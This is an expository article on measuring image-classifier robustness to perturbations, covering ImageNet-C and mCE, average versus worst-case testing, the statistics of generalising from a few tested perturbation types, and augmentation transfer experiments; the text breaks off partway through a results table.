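# Whether robustness to a few tested perturbations carries over to unknown real-world noise, and how to choose the perturbations for a test

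## What a perturbation test measures

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) defines robustness broadly as "the preservation of functionality under changing conditions". The definition doesn't specify which conditions, and researchers have interpreted it in so many ways that *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 machine learning papers, calls the notion ill-defined. In practice, most people test robustness by taking inputs whose correct answers they know, disturbing them in a few chosen ways, and counting how often the model still answers correctly. For example, they might blur a photograph or add typing errors to a sentence. A model that does well then tends to be called "robust" without qualification, although in use it will encounter disturbances that the testers didn't think of.

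A *perturbation* is a change to a model's input, output or surroundings that does not change the correct answer or the goal of the task. For example, a blurred photograph of a frog still shows a frog. A *perturbation type* is one kind of perturbation, such as motion blur, and usually comes from one procedure with adjustable settings. *Severity* is the strength setting, and a *perturbation suite* is all the types and severities used in one evaluation.

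### ImageNet-C as an example

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the suite that many later ones copy. They began with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in which each picture carries the name of one of 1,000 object classes, and took the validation images, which researchers keep out of training. To these they applied 15 perturbation types in four groups:

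- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich had a physical cause in mind for most of their 15 corruption types. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly toward an object. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 combinations. Where possible, the program also randomizes the corruption, so that the fog, for example, differs from picture to picture.

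Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the suite's 15 types to be *held-out perturbation types*, new to the model at test time. They discouraged training on these types because a model fitted to them would look more robust than it is. For use during development, they supplied four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

A perturbation is supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, but the most severe ones can make that answer hard to determine. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal image representations, excludes severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the highest level, because the damage often hides the object. We may learn little about a model from a wrong answer at that level, since the image may no longer contain enough information to identify the object.

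### Mean corruption error

Some types are harder than others. Fog often hides an object, and a change in brightness seldom does, so a plain average of error rates would mix unlike things. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of a fixed reference, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong at severity $s$ of type $c$. The corruption error for that type is

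$$CE^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. Lower is better. Here is the calculation for two types, with made-up error rates in percent:

| | Sev. 1 | Sev. 2 | Sev. 3 | Sev. 4 | Sev. 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, model | 30 | 40 | 55 | 75 | 90 | 290 |
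| Gaussian noise, AlexNet | 62 | 72 | 82 | 90 | 94 | 400 |
| Brightness, model | 20 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 125 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 45 | 47 | 50 | 53 | 55 | 250 |

The corruption error is 290/400 = 72.5% for Gaussian noise and 125/250 = 50% for brightness, and their mean is 61.25%. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and a higher score is worse than AlexNet's.

Dividing by AlexNet's error gives some corruptions more weight than others. AlexNet's average error is 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under brightness changes. If a new model cuts its average error by one percentage point, its corruption error falls by about 1.1 points when the gain is on noise and by about 1.8 when it is on brightness. The weights depend on the error rates of a 2012 network, not on how often noise or glare affects cameras in use.

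Scores have improved greatly since 2019, when ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, had an mCE of 76.7. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for a large image model trained without labels and given a simple ImageNet classifier, with 88.4% accuracy on clean images. In the same comparison, SigLIP 2 has slightly higher clean accuracy (89.1%) but an mCE of 30.0, so mCE measures something beyond clean accuracy. The corruptions are also less new to models than they were, because training images gathered from the web already contain blur and compression artefacts. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem and describes scores on such benchmarks as saturating.

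Researchers still use ImageNet-C, now alongside other benchmarks. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, which adds ten perturbation types, and ImageNet-3DCC, which adds twelve based on three-dimensional effects. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses the mCE formula to score vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 49 perturbation types.

### Average case and worst case

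The 15 types are all *corruptions*: perturbations drawn without regard to the model under test. What Hendrycks and Dietterich set out to measure with them is an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big],$$

the probability that the model $f$ gives the right answer $y$ for a corrupted image $c(x)$, averaged over a set of corruptions $C$. In their definition each corruption counts in proportion to roughly how often it occurs in the world. The benchmark cannot do that, since nobody has those frequencies, and gives each of the 15 types an equal place in the mean.

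A *worst-case perturbation* is one that somebody searched for because it harms this particular model. The tester sets a limit $b$ on the size of the change and counts an image as correct only if the model withstands everything within it:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert\le b\big).$$

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) compares random noise with worst-case perturbations geometrically. An image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. For random noise, the paper measures how far the point must move in a randomly chosen direction before the model's answer changes. For the worst case, it measures the shortest such distance in any direction, which can never be longer than the distance in a random one.

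*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a network trained to resist such searches classifies 79.1% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. When each colour value may change by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, which people barely notice, accuracy falls to 55.6% with one search procedure and to 53.1% with AutoAttack, a combination of several. A search can miss failures, as the difference between these two results shows, so the true worst-case accuracy is at most 53.1%.

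Most such searches use the gradient of the model's loss (its numerical measure of error) with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel's value increases. Testers who have the model's weights can compute this gradient in a single backward pass through the network, and it gives them a direction in which to push all the pixels at once. A tester with only *black-box access*, who sees inputs and outputs but no weights, has to estimate that direction from many queries. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used only the sign of each entry in the gradient, moving every pixel up or down by the same tiny amount, and this changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time.

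A better average score under corruptions does not imply a better worst-case score, or the reverse, so a tester cannot run one test and skip the other. The appendix of *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports results for two versions of ResNet-50 with similar clean accuracy. The version trained on pictures repainted in artistic styles scores 60.2% on clean images, 39.4% on average under corruptions and 19.3% under worst-case search. The version trained against worst-case perturbations scores 57.9%, 31.8% and 56.3%, so it is more robust to worst-case search but less robust to corruptions on average. Still, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues, with some justification, that errors under random noise and errors under worst-case search are two forms of one phenomenon,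 and that work on one should help the other.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) takes a middle course between worst-case and average performance. It requires the model to be right for at least a share $1-\rho$ of the perturbations around each image, with the tolerance $\rho$ set in advance. A few rare failures therefore don't decide the result, and good performance around one image can't make up for frequent failures around another.

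### The robustness gap

The *robustness gap* is a model's performance on clean inputs minus its performance on perturbed inputs. It is a sensible measure of how much a perturbation lowers one model's performance, but when two models are compared, it can favor the one that performs worse on perturbed inputs.

A model can lose less accuracy under perturbation than another and still be less accurate on perturbed images. Suppose model A classifies 90% of clean images and 70% of perturbed ones correctly, and model B classifies 60% and 50%. B's accuracy drops by 10 points and A's by 20, so B is twice as robust by this measure, but A is more accurate on both kinds of image. The ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy has the same problem. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) uses this ratio and warns that an untrained model guessing at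 random would get a perfect score, because perturbation would not lower its accuracy. The paper therefore compares scores only between models with similar clean accuracy, which seems the right rule for accuracy drops too.

This happens with real models. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. These renditions are a *distribution shift*, meaning any difference between training data and the data in use, but the gap is calculated the same way. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 7.9% of the normal pictures wrong and 63.9% of the renditions, a gap of 56.0 points. A version with worst-case training had a smaller gap, 43.5 points, but made more errors on both sets (25.1% and 68.6%). Clean accuracy usually differs when one of the models has had such training. In the comparisons in *VanillaBench*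 (2026), models built for worst-case robustness are always less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images.

ImageNet-C also has a score based on the gap between clean and corrupted error, the relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's figure. ResNet-50 gets 76.7 on the plain mCE and 105.0 on the relative one, so it makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption increases its error slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from the relative score that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two architectures. Somebody choosing a classifier for a foggy harbour would care mostly about how many mistakes it makes on corrupted images.

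A gap can also understate the disturbance, because it subtracts gains from losses. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 images right, and a perturbation spoils 20 of those answers but by luck corrects 4 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 64%, a relative drop of 20%, though the model lost 25% of its correct answers. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, checked this for 36 models and 19 perturbations and found that the relative drop understated the share of spoiled answers by about 3 percentage points on average. That difference is small and mostly leaves the ranking of models unchanged, but clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and the share of spoiled answers together tell readers more than the gap alone.

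### From a test score to unknown noise

Suppose a firm has tested a delivery robot's camera model on a suite like ImageNet-C and got good results. It now wants to know how the robot will perform in its first winter, when road salt dries in streaks on the lens. Predicting this from the test score takes three steps, and each needs different evidence.

The firm tested some images with random draws of one type of noise, such as Gaussian noise, and infers that the model would do about as well on other images with noise from the same program. This is ordinary sampling, and testing more images makes the inference more reliable, but it holds only for the settings in the test. *SwordBench* shows that the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, drops visibly from severity 3 onward under Gaussian noise and only from severity 4 under shot noise, so a test that stopped at severity 2 would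 have found little loss of accuracy under either.

**From tested types to untested types.** Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that better results on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains" because its corruptions are diverse and numerous. That is a reasonable hope, but it is the weak point of the argument, because they chose the 15 types themselves rather than drawing them at random from all possible disturbances. Adding more images doesn't help, since the sample for this step is 15 types, or perhaps nearer four if the members of a group behave alike. When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a noise-removal filter in front of ResNet-50, the mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They attribute this to the filter also removing fine detail from pictures with other kinds of damage, which cancelled the gains on noise. If they had tested only noise, the filter might well have looked like an improvement.

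**From synthetic noise to real noise.** *Synthetic noise* is disturbance that a program generates and applies to clean data. *Real noise* arises in the world and is recorded along with the data. ImageNet-C generates its fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which produces random cloud-like textures, and lays it over a photograph taken in clear air. In real fog, distant objects fade more than near ones, lamps have halos, and the camera may well change its exposure. A model could therefore handle the synthetic fog but fail in real fog, or the reverse. To check whether robustness to synthetic blur carries over to real blur, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 Flickr photographs that were already blurry.

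A question may not need every step. If the suite contains synthetic motion blur and the firm only wants to know about real motion blur, it can skip the step from tested to untested types. The question about salt streaks is harder, because the suite has no synthetic version of them and no one has photographed them for the test.

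## What a finite list of perturbations can show about an unlisted one

We can work out how much the firm can learn about salt streaks from its test suite by treating the tested perturbation types as a sample, as testers already do with the images.

### The variance of a mean score

Let $y_{kj}$ be 1 if the model gets example $j$ wrong under perturbation type $k$, and 0 otherwise. We can split it into three parts:

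$$y_{kj}=\mu+a_k+e_{kj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean error over all the types that might have been in the suite, $a_k$ is how much harder or easier type $k$ is than that, and $e_{kj}$ is whatever is peculiar to the example. The $a_k$ have standard deviation $\tau$ and the $e_{kj}$ have standard deviation $\sigma$. With $K$ types and $n$ separate examples for each, the mean score averages $K$ values of $a_k$ and $nK$ values of $e_{kj}$. The variance of an average of independent values is the variance of one value divided by how many there are, so

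$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2}{nK}.$$

More examples shrink the second term toward zero and leave the first where it was. Only more types reduce the first term. If the tester can afford $N=nK$ examples in total, the second term is $\sigma^2/N$ however they are divided up, so many types with few examples each beat few types with many examples, provided that new types cost little to make. (Most suites run the same images through every type. That adds a term for how hard the images themselves are, which also shrinks as $n$ grows.)

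The same limit appears elsewhere in AI evaluation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied leaderboards for AI agents, where a score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools. Each of the nine benchmarks on one leaderboard covered only two or three scaffolds. Adding any number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.097. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives a similar limit for benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers, because some judges favor some systems and only adding judges reduces that error. Brain-imaging researchers call ignoring this kind of variance the "stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy" (*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy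 in task fMRI*).

### Predicting an eleventh type

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives error rates for the ten types of corruption in ImageNet-C-bar. The baseline below is a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. AugMix is a training method that blends randomly altered copies of each picture.

| Perturbation type | Baseline error (%) | AugMix error (%) | Difference |
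|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-noise sample | 68.6 | 43.2 | −25.4 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 72.2 | +0.5 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 46.1 | −3.3 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 76.3 | −8.4 |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0 | 67.4 | −11.6 |
| Brownish noise | 37.5 | 38.8 | +1.3 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 32.4 | −1.9 |
| Sparkles | 32.4 | 32.3 | −0.1 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | 76.4 | −0.3 |
| Refraction | 42.8 | 39.2 | −3.6 |
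| **Mean** | 57.7 | 52.4 | −5.3 |
| **Standard deviation** | 20.4 | 18.4 | 8.2 |

The baseline's mean error is 57.7%, with a standard error of $20.4/\sqrt{10}\approx 6.5$ points. The number of images per type barely affects this standard error. For right-or-wrong answers, the per-image standard deviation $\sigma$ is at most 50 points, so the standard error would be about 6.47 points with 1,000 separate images per type and 6.45 with 50,000. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 100 types.

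The standard error describes the mean over many types, but the firm wants to know about one new type, which will have its own departure from the mean. The usual 95% prediction range adds that in:

$$57.7\pm 2.26\times 20.4\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{10}}\;\approx\;57.7\pm 48.4,$$

where 2.26 is the multiplier from the t-distribution for ten observations. The range runs from 9% to 106%. An error rate above 100% is impossible, of course, and the calculation produces one because it assumes a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. Redoing it with log-odds, which keep the result between 0 and 100%, gives 14% to 93%. That says almost nothing about how the model will do on an eleventh type.

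Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a range of this kind, with a slightly larger multiplier, for medicine, where a treatment's effect differs from study to study. To show how misleading a mean can be by itself, they constructed 80 very inconsistent studies with exactly the same mean and standard error as eight consistent real trials. If we don't assume a normal distribution, we can use Chebyshev's inequality, but it guarantees only that at least 95% of values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. Here that is 91 points either way, which covers every possible error rate.

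A 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects only on average, over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated many such intervals. In one setting with five studies, average coverage was near 95%, but 60% of the intervals from one method covered more than 99% of the true effects, while a few covered only 20 to 60%. A tester who has a single interval from a handful of perturbation types can't tell whether its coverage is that low.

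Comparing two models on the same types works better, because a type that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the spread cancels. AugMix lowers the error by 5.3 points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 8.2 points rather than 20. The 95% interval for the mean change in error is about −11 to +0.6 points, so AugMix likely, but not certainly, helps on average over types like these. For one new type, the range widens to about −25 to +14. One type, the blue-noise sample, accounts for nearly half of the total gain.

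Jiang, Liu and colleagues make the same distinction for robots in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026). They trained control programs on seven simulated tasks, with an object displaced in both camera views. Success was 3.3 points lower on average (90% interval 0.6 to 6.3) when the views disagreed about the direction of the displacement. The researchers warn against reading such an interval as a prediction for a new task.

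### When types are not exchangeable

These calculations assume that the types are *exchangeable*: before seeing any results, the tester has no reason to expect one type to be harder than another, and could shuffle their names without changing any expectation. Exchangeability is a judgment that the types are similar, and it fails if we know of something that makes some of them different from others. As Higgins and colleagues explain, it doesn't require random sampling from a real population.

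Testers usually do know such things. They pick types that they can program, that have a familiar cause and that leave the object recognizable, so disturbances that are hard to simulate seldom get into a suite. To get the ten types in the table, Mintun and colleagues built 30 candidates, kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, and tuned the suite so that the baseline's average error would match its error on ImageNet-C. The baseline's mean of 57.7% is therefore largely a product of the tuning, not an estimate of how hard new types are. The difference between AugMix and the baseline is less affected, because Mintun and colleagues fixed their selection method before looking at how different training methods performed. But that difference was still measured on types chosen for being unlike ImageNet-C, and a real disturbance may well look more like the ones in ImageNet-C.

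If the $K$ types also fall into groups of $m$, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the first term of the variance becomes

$$\frac{\tau^2}{K}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With 16 types in four groups of four and a correlation of 0.8 within each group, the bracket is 3.4, so the 16 types give about as much information as 4.7 independent ones. Adding a fifth kind of blur to a suite that already has four does little to improve a prediction about salt.

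### Deployment risk as a weighted sum

In use, the types don't all occur equally often. Let $w_k$ be the share of inputs that arrive with listed type $k$ (with "no disturbance" as one entry on the list), and $r_k$ the model's error on them. Let $w_0$ be the share with disturbances that aren't on the list, and $r_0$ the error there. The model's overall error in use is then

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k r_k+w_0 r_0 .$$

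A perturbation test estimates the $r_k$, but not $r_0$ or any of the weights. A plain average of the $r_k$ sets every $w_k$ to $1/K$ and $w_0$ to zero.

The weights on the perturbations can matter more than the choice of model. In the table, the baseline's error can range from 32.4%, if every input has sparkles, to 84.7%, if every input has concentric sine waves. AugMix has the better average, but a user whose camera produced mostly brownish noise would be slightly better off with the baseline.

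Without the weights, one can report the highest $r_k$ instead of the average. A weighted average can never exceed its largest entry, so this figure is an upper limit on the error for any mixture of listed types. If we also allow the model to fail on every unlisted disturbance, we get

$$R\le(1-w_0)\max_k r_k+w_0 .$$

For example, if a model gets at most 10% wrong on each listed type and 5% of inputs have an unlisted type, its error in use is at most 14.5%. If 20% do, the limit is 28%. This guarantee holds apart from sampling error in the $r_k$, but it needs a value for $w_0$, which has to come from records of use, not from the suite. The maximum depends on one type, and adding a type to the suite can raise it but never lower it, so maxima from suites of different sizes are hard to compare. An average seems the better summary when the weights are roughly known and single failures do little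 harm, and the maximum when a failure under one type would be serious.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, use a stricter measure for security, where an attacker can choose a different perturbation type for each input. They count an input as a failure if any type causes an error on it. If two types each cause errors on a different 20% of the images, the average error and the highest $r_k$ are both 20%, but the error by this measure is 40%.

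Disturbances can also occur together, as when a camera shakes in fog, and a combination is a separate type of disturbance. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, to withstand both tiny pixel changes and small rotations and shifts. It classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker could use either one, but 56.0% when the attacker could blend the two, each at reduced strength.

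### Random and worst-case shifts

*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022) discusses the same choice between average and worst case for distribution shifts in general. A statistician can assume either that the new data differ from the old at random or that they differ in the most damaging way possible within some limit.

For the worst case, they set a limit $\kappa$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For data from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the confidence interval for the new mean is then the old sample mean plus or minus

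$$\frac{z}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{2\kappa},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 10,000 observations and $\kappa=0.02$, the first part is about 0.02 and the second is 0.2. More data shrink only the first part. Somebody also has to choose $\kappa$ in advance, and because the method assumes the most harmful shift of that size, even a small value can overturn a finding.

In the random model, every event becomes slightly more or less likely in the new setting, with no direction favored. The variance of a sample mean then has two parts:

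$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f)\approx\Bigl(\frac1n+s^2\Bigr)\operatorname{Var}(f),$$

where $f$ is the quantity being averaged and $s^2$ is the strength of the random shift. The $s^2$ doesn't shrink with more data, for the same reason that $\tau^2/K$ doesn't shrink with more images. It is like having $K=1$, since all the data come from one setting and share its peculiarities. In an example with 1,000 observations and a moderate shift, the ordinary formula gives only about a quarter of the true variance. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann suggest estimating the strength of the shift from several estimates that ought to agree: if they differ by more than sampling can explain, the excess indicates how large the shift is.

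Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, treat the difference between data from two places as a systematic shift plus a random one. They correct the systematic part, such as one hospital having older patients, by giving some observations more weight, and reduce the random part by pooling data from both places. On three real multi-site datasets, their method had smaller errors than reweighting alone.

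Which model of the shift is right depends on what causes the shift. The random model is plausible when many small, unrelated things differ, as they might for a delivery robot that moves between two cities with similar streets and weather. It fits salt on the lens poorly, because salt is a single large cause that pushes every picture in the same direction. A worst-case limit wide enough to include heavy salt would probably include so much else that no tested model could pass.

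### Why a link to the tested types is necessary

Two models could give identical answers to every input in a test, clean or perturbed, yet on pictures with salt streaks, which the test doesn't contain, one could always be right and the other always wrong. No analysis of the test results could tell these models apart, however many perturbation types and images the test had. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann write more generally that "any statistical finding breaks down under arbitrary distributional shifts".

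To say anything about salt we therefore need an assumption that connects it to what was tested. Exchangeability is one such assumption, and gives the very wide ranges above. Similarity could give narrower ones. Suppose we can measure a distance $d$ between perturbation types, and know that the model's error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

$$|r_{\text{new}}-r_k|\le L\,d(\text{new},k).$$

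If the error on a tested type is 10% and the right-hand side is 5 points, the error on the new type is at most 15%. This assumption has some support, since Mintun and colleagues found that training on altered images helps most with corruptions that look similar. But $L$ can't be determined from a benchmark score, and a distance that works for blur may not work for streaks.

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that no change below a certain size alters the model's answer on an image, so it also covers unlisted changes below that size. These proofs usually cover only changes too small to matter to a person, so they usually wouldn't cover a streak of salt, which can turn a whole group of pixels white.

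### Robustness to one type can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to one type of perturbation can rule out robustness to another. They consider two kinds of worst-case perturbation. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation may change every number in the input, but each only by a small amount. An $\ell_1$ perturbation has a limit on the total change, which may all be made to one number.

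In their toy problem, the correct answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ for a constant $\alpha$. If $p_0$ is 95%, $d$ is 10,000 and $\alpha$ is 2, then $\eta=0.02$, so a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of the weak features has the right sign about 98% of the time. A classifier can do well on clean inputs by using either the strong feature or the sum.

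An attacker who can shift every number by up to $2\eta=0.04$ can move the mean of each weak feature from $+0.02$ to $-0.02$ or the reverse, which makes the classifier that uses the sum wrong about 98% of the time. The strong feature barely changes. If the attacker can instead shift any number by any amount, as long as the sizes of the shifts add up to at most 2, they can flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$, which ruins the classifier that uses it. Applying the same total shift to the weak features would change their sum by only 2, when its typical size is about 200.

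A cleverer classifier that combined both sources wouldn't escape. When the correct answer is $+1$ and the attacker reverses the weak features, the strong feature points to $+1$ and the weak ones to $-1$. When the correct answer is $-1$ and the attacker flips the strong feature, the result is statistically the same input. Any classifier has to treat the two cases alike, and being right on one means being wrong on the other. Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that it answers $+1$ to such an input, and $p_{-+}$ the probability that it answers $+1$ to the opposite mix. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

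$$A_\infty=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+}),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-}),$$

which add up to exactly 1. A classifier with 95% accuracy under the first attack therefore has 5% under the second, and the average can't be better than a coin toss. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs *mutually exclusive perturbations*. They prove a slightly weaker result for $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations or shifts. With shifts of up to three pixels and at least 200 weak features, separate classifiers can keep the error below 10% under each attack, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

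The proof concerns worst-case perturbations, not random corruptions, and Tramèr and Boneh point out that their toy data are much simpler than real data. The two attacks make toy inputs with opposite answers indistinguishable, whereas a person can usually still recognize a real photograph after either kind of change. The conflict was milder in their experiments on CIFAR-10. A model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes had 71.0% accuracy under them, but 16.4% when the attacker could also use $\ell_1$ changes. Training against both raised the 16.4% to 61.1%, about 5 points below the 66.2% that would have been possible with no conflict.

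## Experiments that train on some perturbations and test on others

To look for links between perturbation types, researchers can train a network on some types and test it on others. Each held-out type stands in for unknown noise like the salt streaks, but researchers can measure how well the network handles it.

### Two kinds of noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared how well people and neural networks classify corrupted photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose a category. The experiments used twelve kinds of corruption, including blur, low contrast, rotation and noise. People were more robust to nearly all of them than three standard networks trained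 only on ordinary photographs. One of those networks, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong noise.

They then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on corrupted pictures, with one corruption per network. These networks consistently beat the human observers by a large margin on the corruption they were trained on. On the other corruptions, the training helped a little in a few cases and did harm in others.

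In the most striking failure, a network trained on uniform noise scored close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa, even though the two look much alike to a person. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed bounds, to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white.

To test whether a single corruption offers too little variety to learn from, Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on every corruption except one of the two noises. Both networks reached high accuracy on the eight corruptions they were trained on, but only about 11 to 14% on the noise left out, so training on the other noise apparently helped very little. The images still contained enough information to identify the objects, since a network trained on the left-out noise gets above 70%.

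Such a network would have scored excellently on a suite of those eight corruptions, and the test would not have revealed the failure. This is why Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the types in their test. But excluding the exact test types from training may not be enough if the training includes something similar.

### Measuring how similar two perturbations are

*Data augmentation* means training on altered copies of the training images. Mintun and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of augmentation, and tested them all on motion blur, which none had trained on. The networks trained with geometric augmentations, such as shifting the picture sideways, still did much better than a network trained on clean images, while those trained with color changes did no better. This is probably because the training procedure laid several altered copies of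 a picture over one another, and overlaid copies with slightly different shifts look like blur.

To measure this kind of similarity, they represent every alteration as a point in a space. They take a network trained on ordinary images and use its last hidden layer, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\hat f(x)$, called features. For an alteration $t$, they apply it to a fixed sample of images and average the change in the features:

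$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two alterations lie close together if they change the features in the same way, even if they do quite different things to individual pixels.

A training scheme produces many different alterations, so we also need a distance between a whole scheme and a corruption. The distance between the average alteration and the average corruption predicts errors badly. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, this distance to impulse noise grew steadily as the share of impulse noise fell. But the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero, evidently because a network needs only a few examples of a corruption to learn to handle it.

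They therefore use the distance from the average corruption to the closest alteration in a large sample, which they call the *minimal sample distance*:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\rVert .$$

Here $A$ is a sample of alterations drawn from the training scheme $p_a$, and $p_c$ is the distribution of the corruption. Suppose a corruption lies at 10 on a line. One scheme produces alterations at 0 and at 10 equally often, so its average is 5 units away, but its minimal sample distance is 0. Another scheme produces alterations only at 7, so its average is only 3 units away, and its minimal sample distance is also 3. Judged by minimal sample distance, the first scheme should prepare a model better for this corruption.

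For the main test, they took nine simple alterations, five geometric and four of color, and trained a network on each possible subset, which gives $2^9=512$ training schemes. For each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, applied here to CIFAR-10, they calculated the rank correlation between a scheme's distance to the corruption and the resulting network's error on it. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and lowest for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). The results were similar when they took the features from a different network.

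The pattern also makes sense for individual alterations. Solarizing a picture adds bright pixels, much as impulse noise does, and schemes that included it were far closer to impulse noise than schemes that didn't. Likewise, schemes that included sideways shifts, which resemble motion blur, were far closer to motion blur. Neither alteration much changed the distance to the other corruption.

This is good evidence that robustness spreads between similar perturbations, but a rank correlation only ranks training schemes, so the firm can't use it to find $L$, the points of error per unit of distance in the similarity bound. To calculate the distance to salt streaks, the firm would also need pictures of the same scenes with and without salt, or a program that imitates the salt.

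### Ten corruptions unlike the first fifteen

If augmentation methods do well on ImageNet-C because their alterations resemble its corruptions, their advantage should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this prediction.

They adapted their 30 candidate types from image filters and noise patterns available online, and gave each one ten strengths, all mild enough for a person to recognize the object. Then they drew 100,000 suites of ten types at random, keeping only those on which an ordinary network had about the same average error as on ImageNet-C. Without this condition, the method would tend to choose the harshest corruptions, since heavy damage moves the features farther. For each suite, they measured how far its corruptions were, on average, from the nearest one in ImageNet-C. The final suite consisted of the ten types that added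 most to this distance.

The table gives the error rates of ResNet-50 with different training methods. AutoAugment uses a learned combination of standard alterations. Stylized-ImageNet repaints pictures in artistic styles, Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches, ANT adds noise that a second network learns to make harmful, and DeepAugment alters a network's internal representation of the picture. "Gain kept" is a method's reduction in error from the baseline on ImageNet-C-bar, as a share of its reduction on ImageNet-C.

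| Training method | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Change | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 | |
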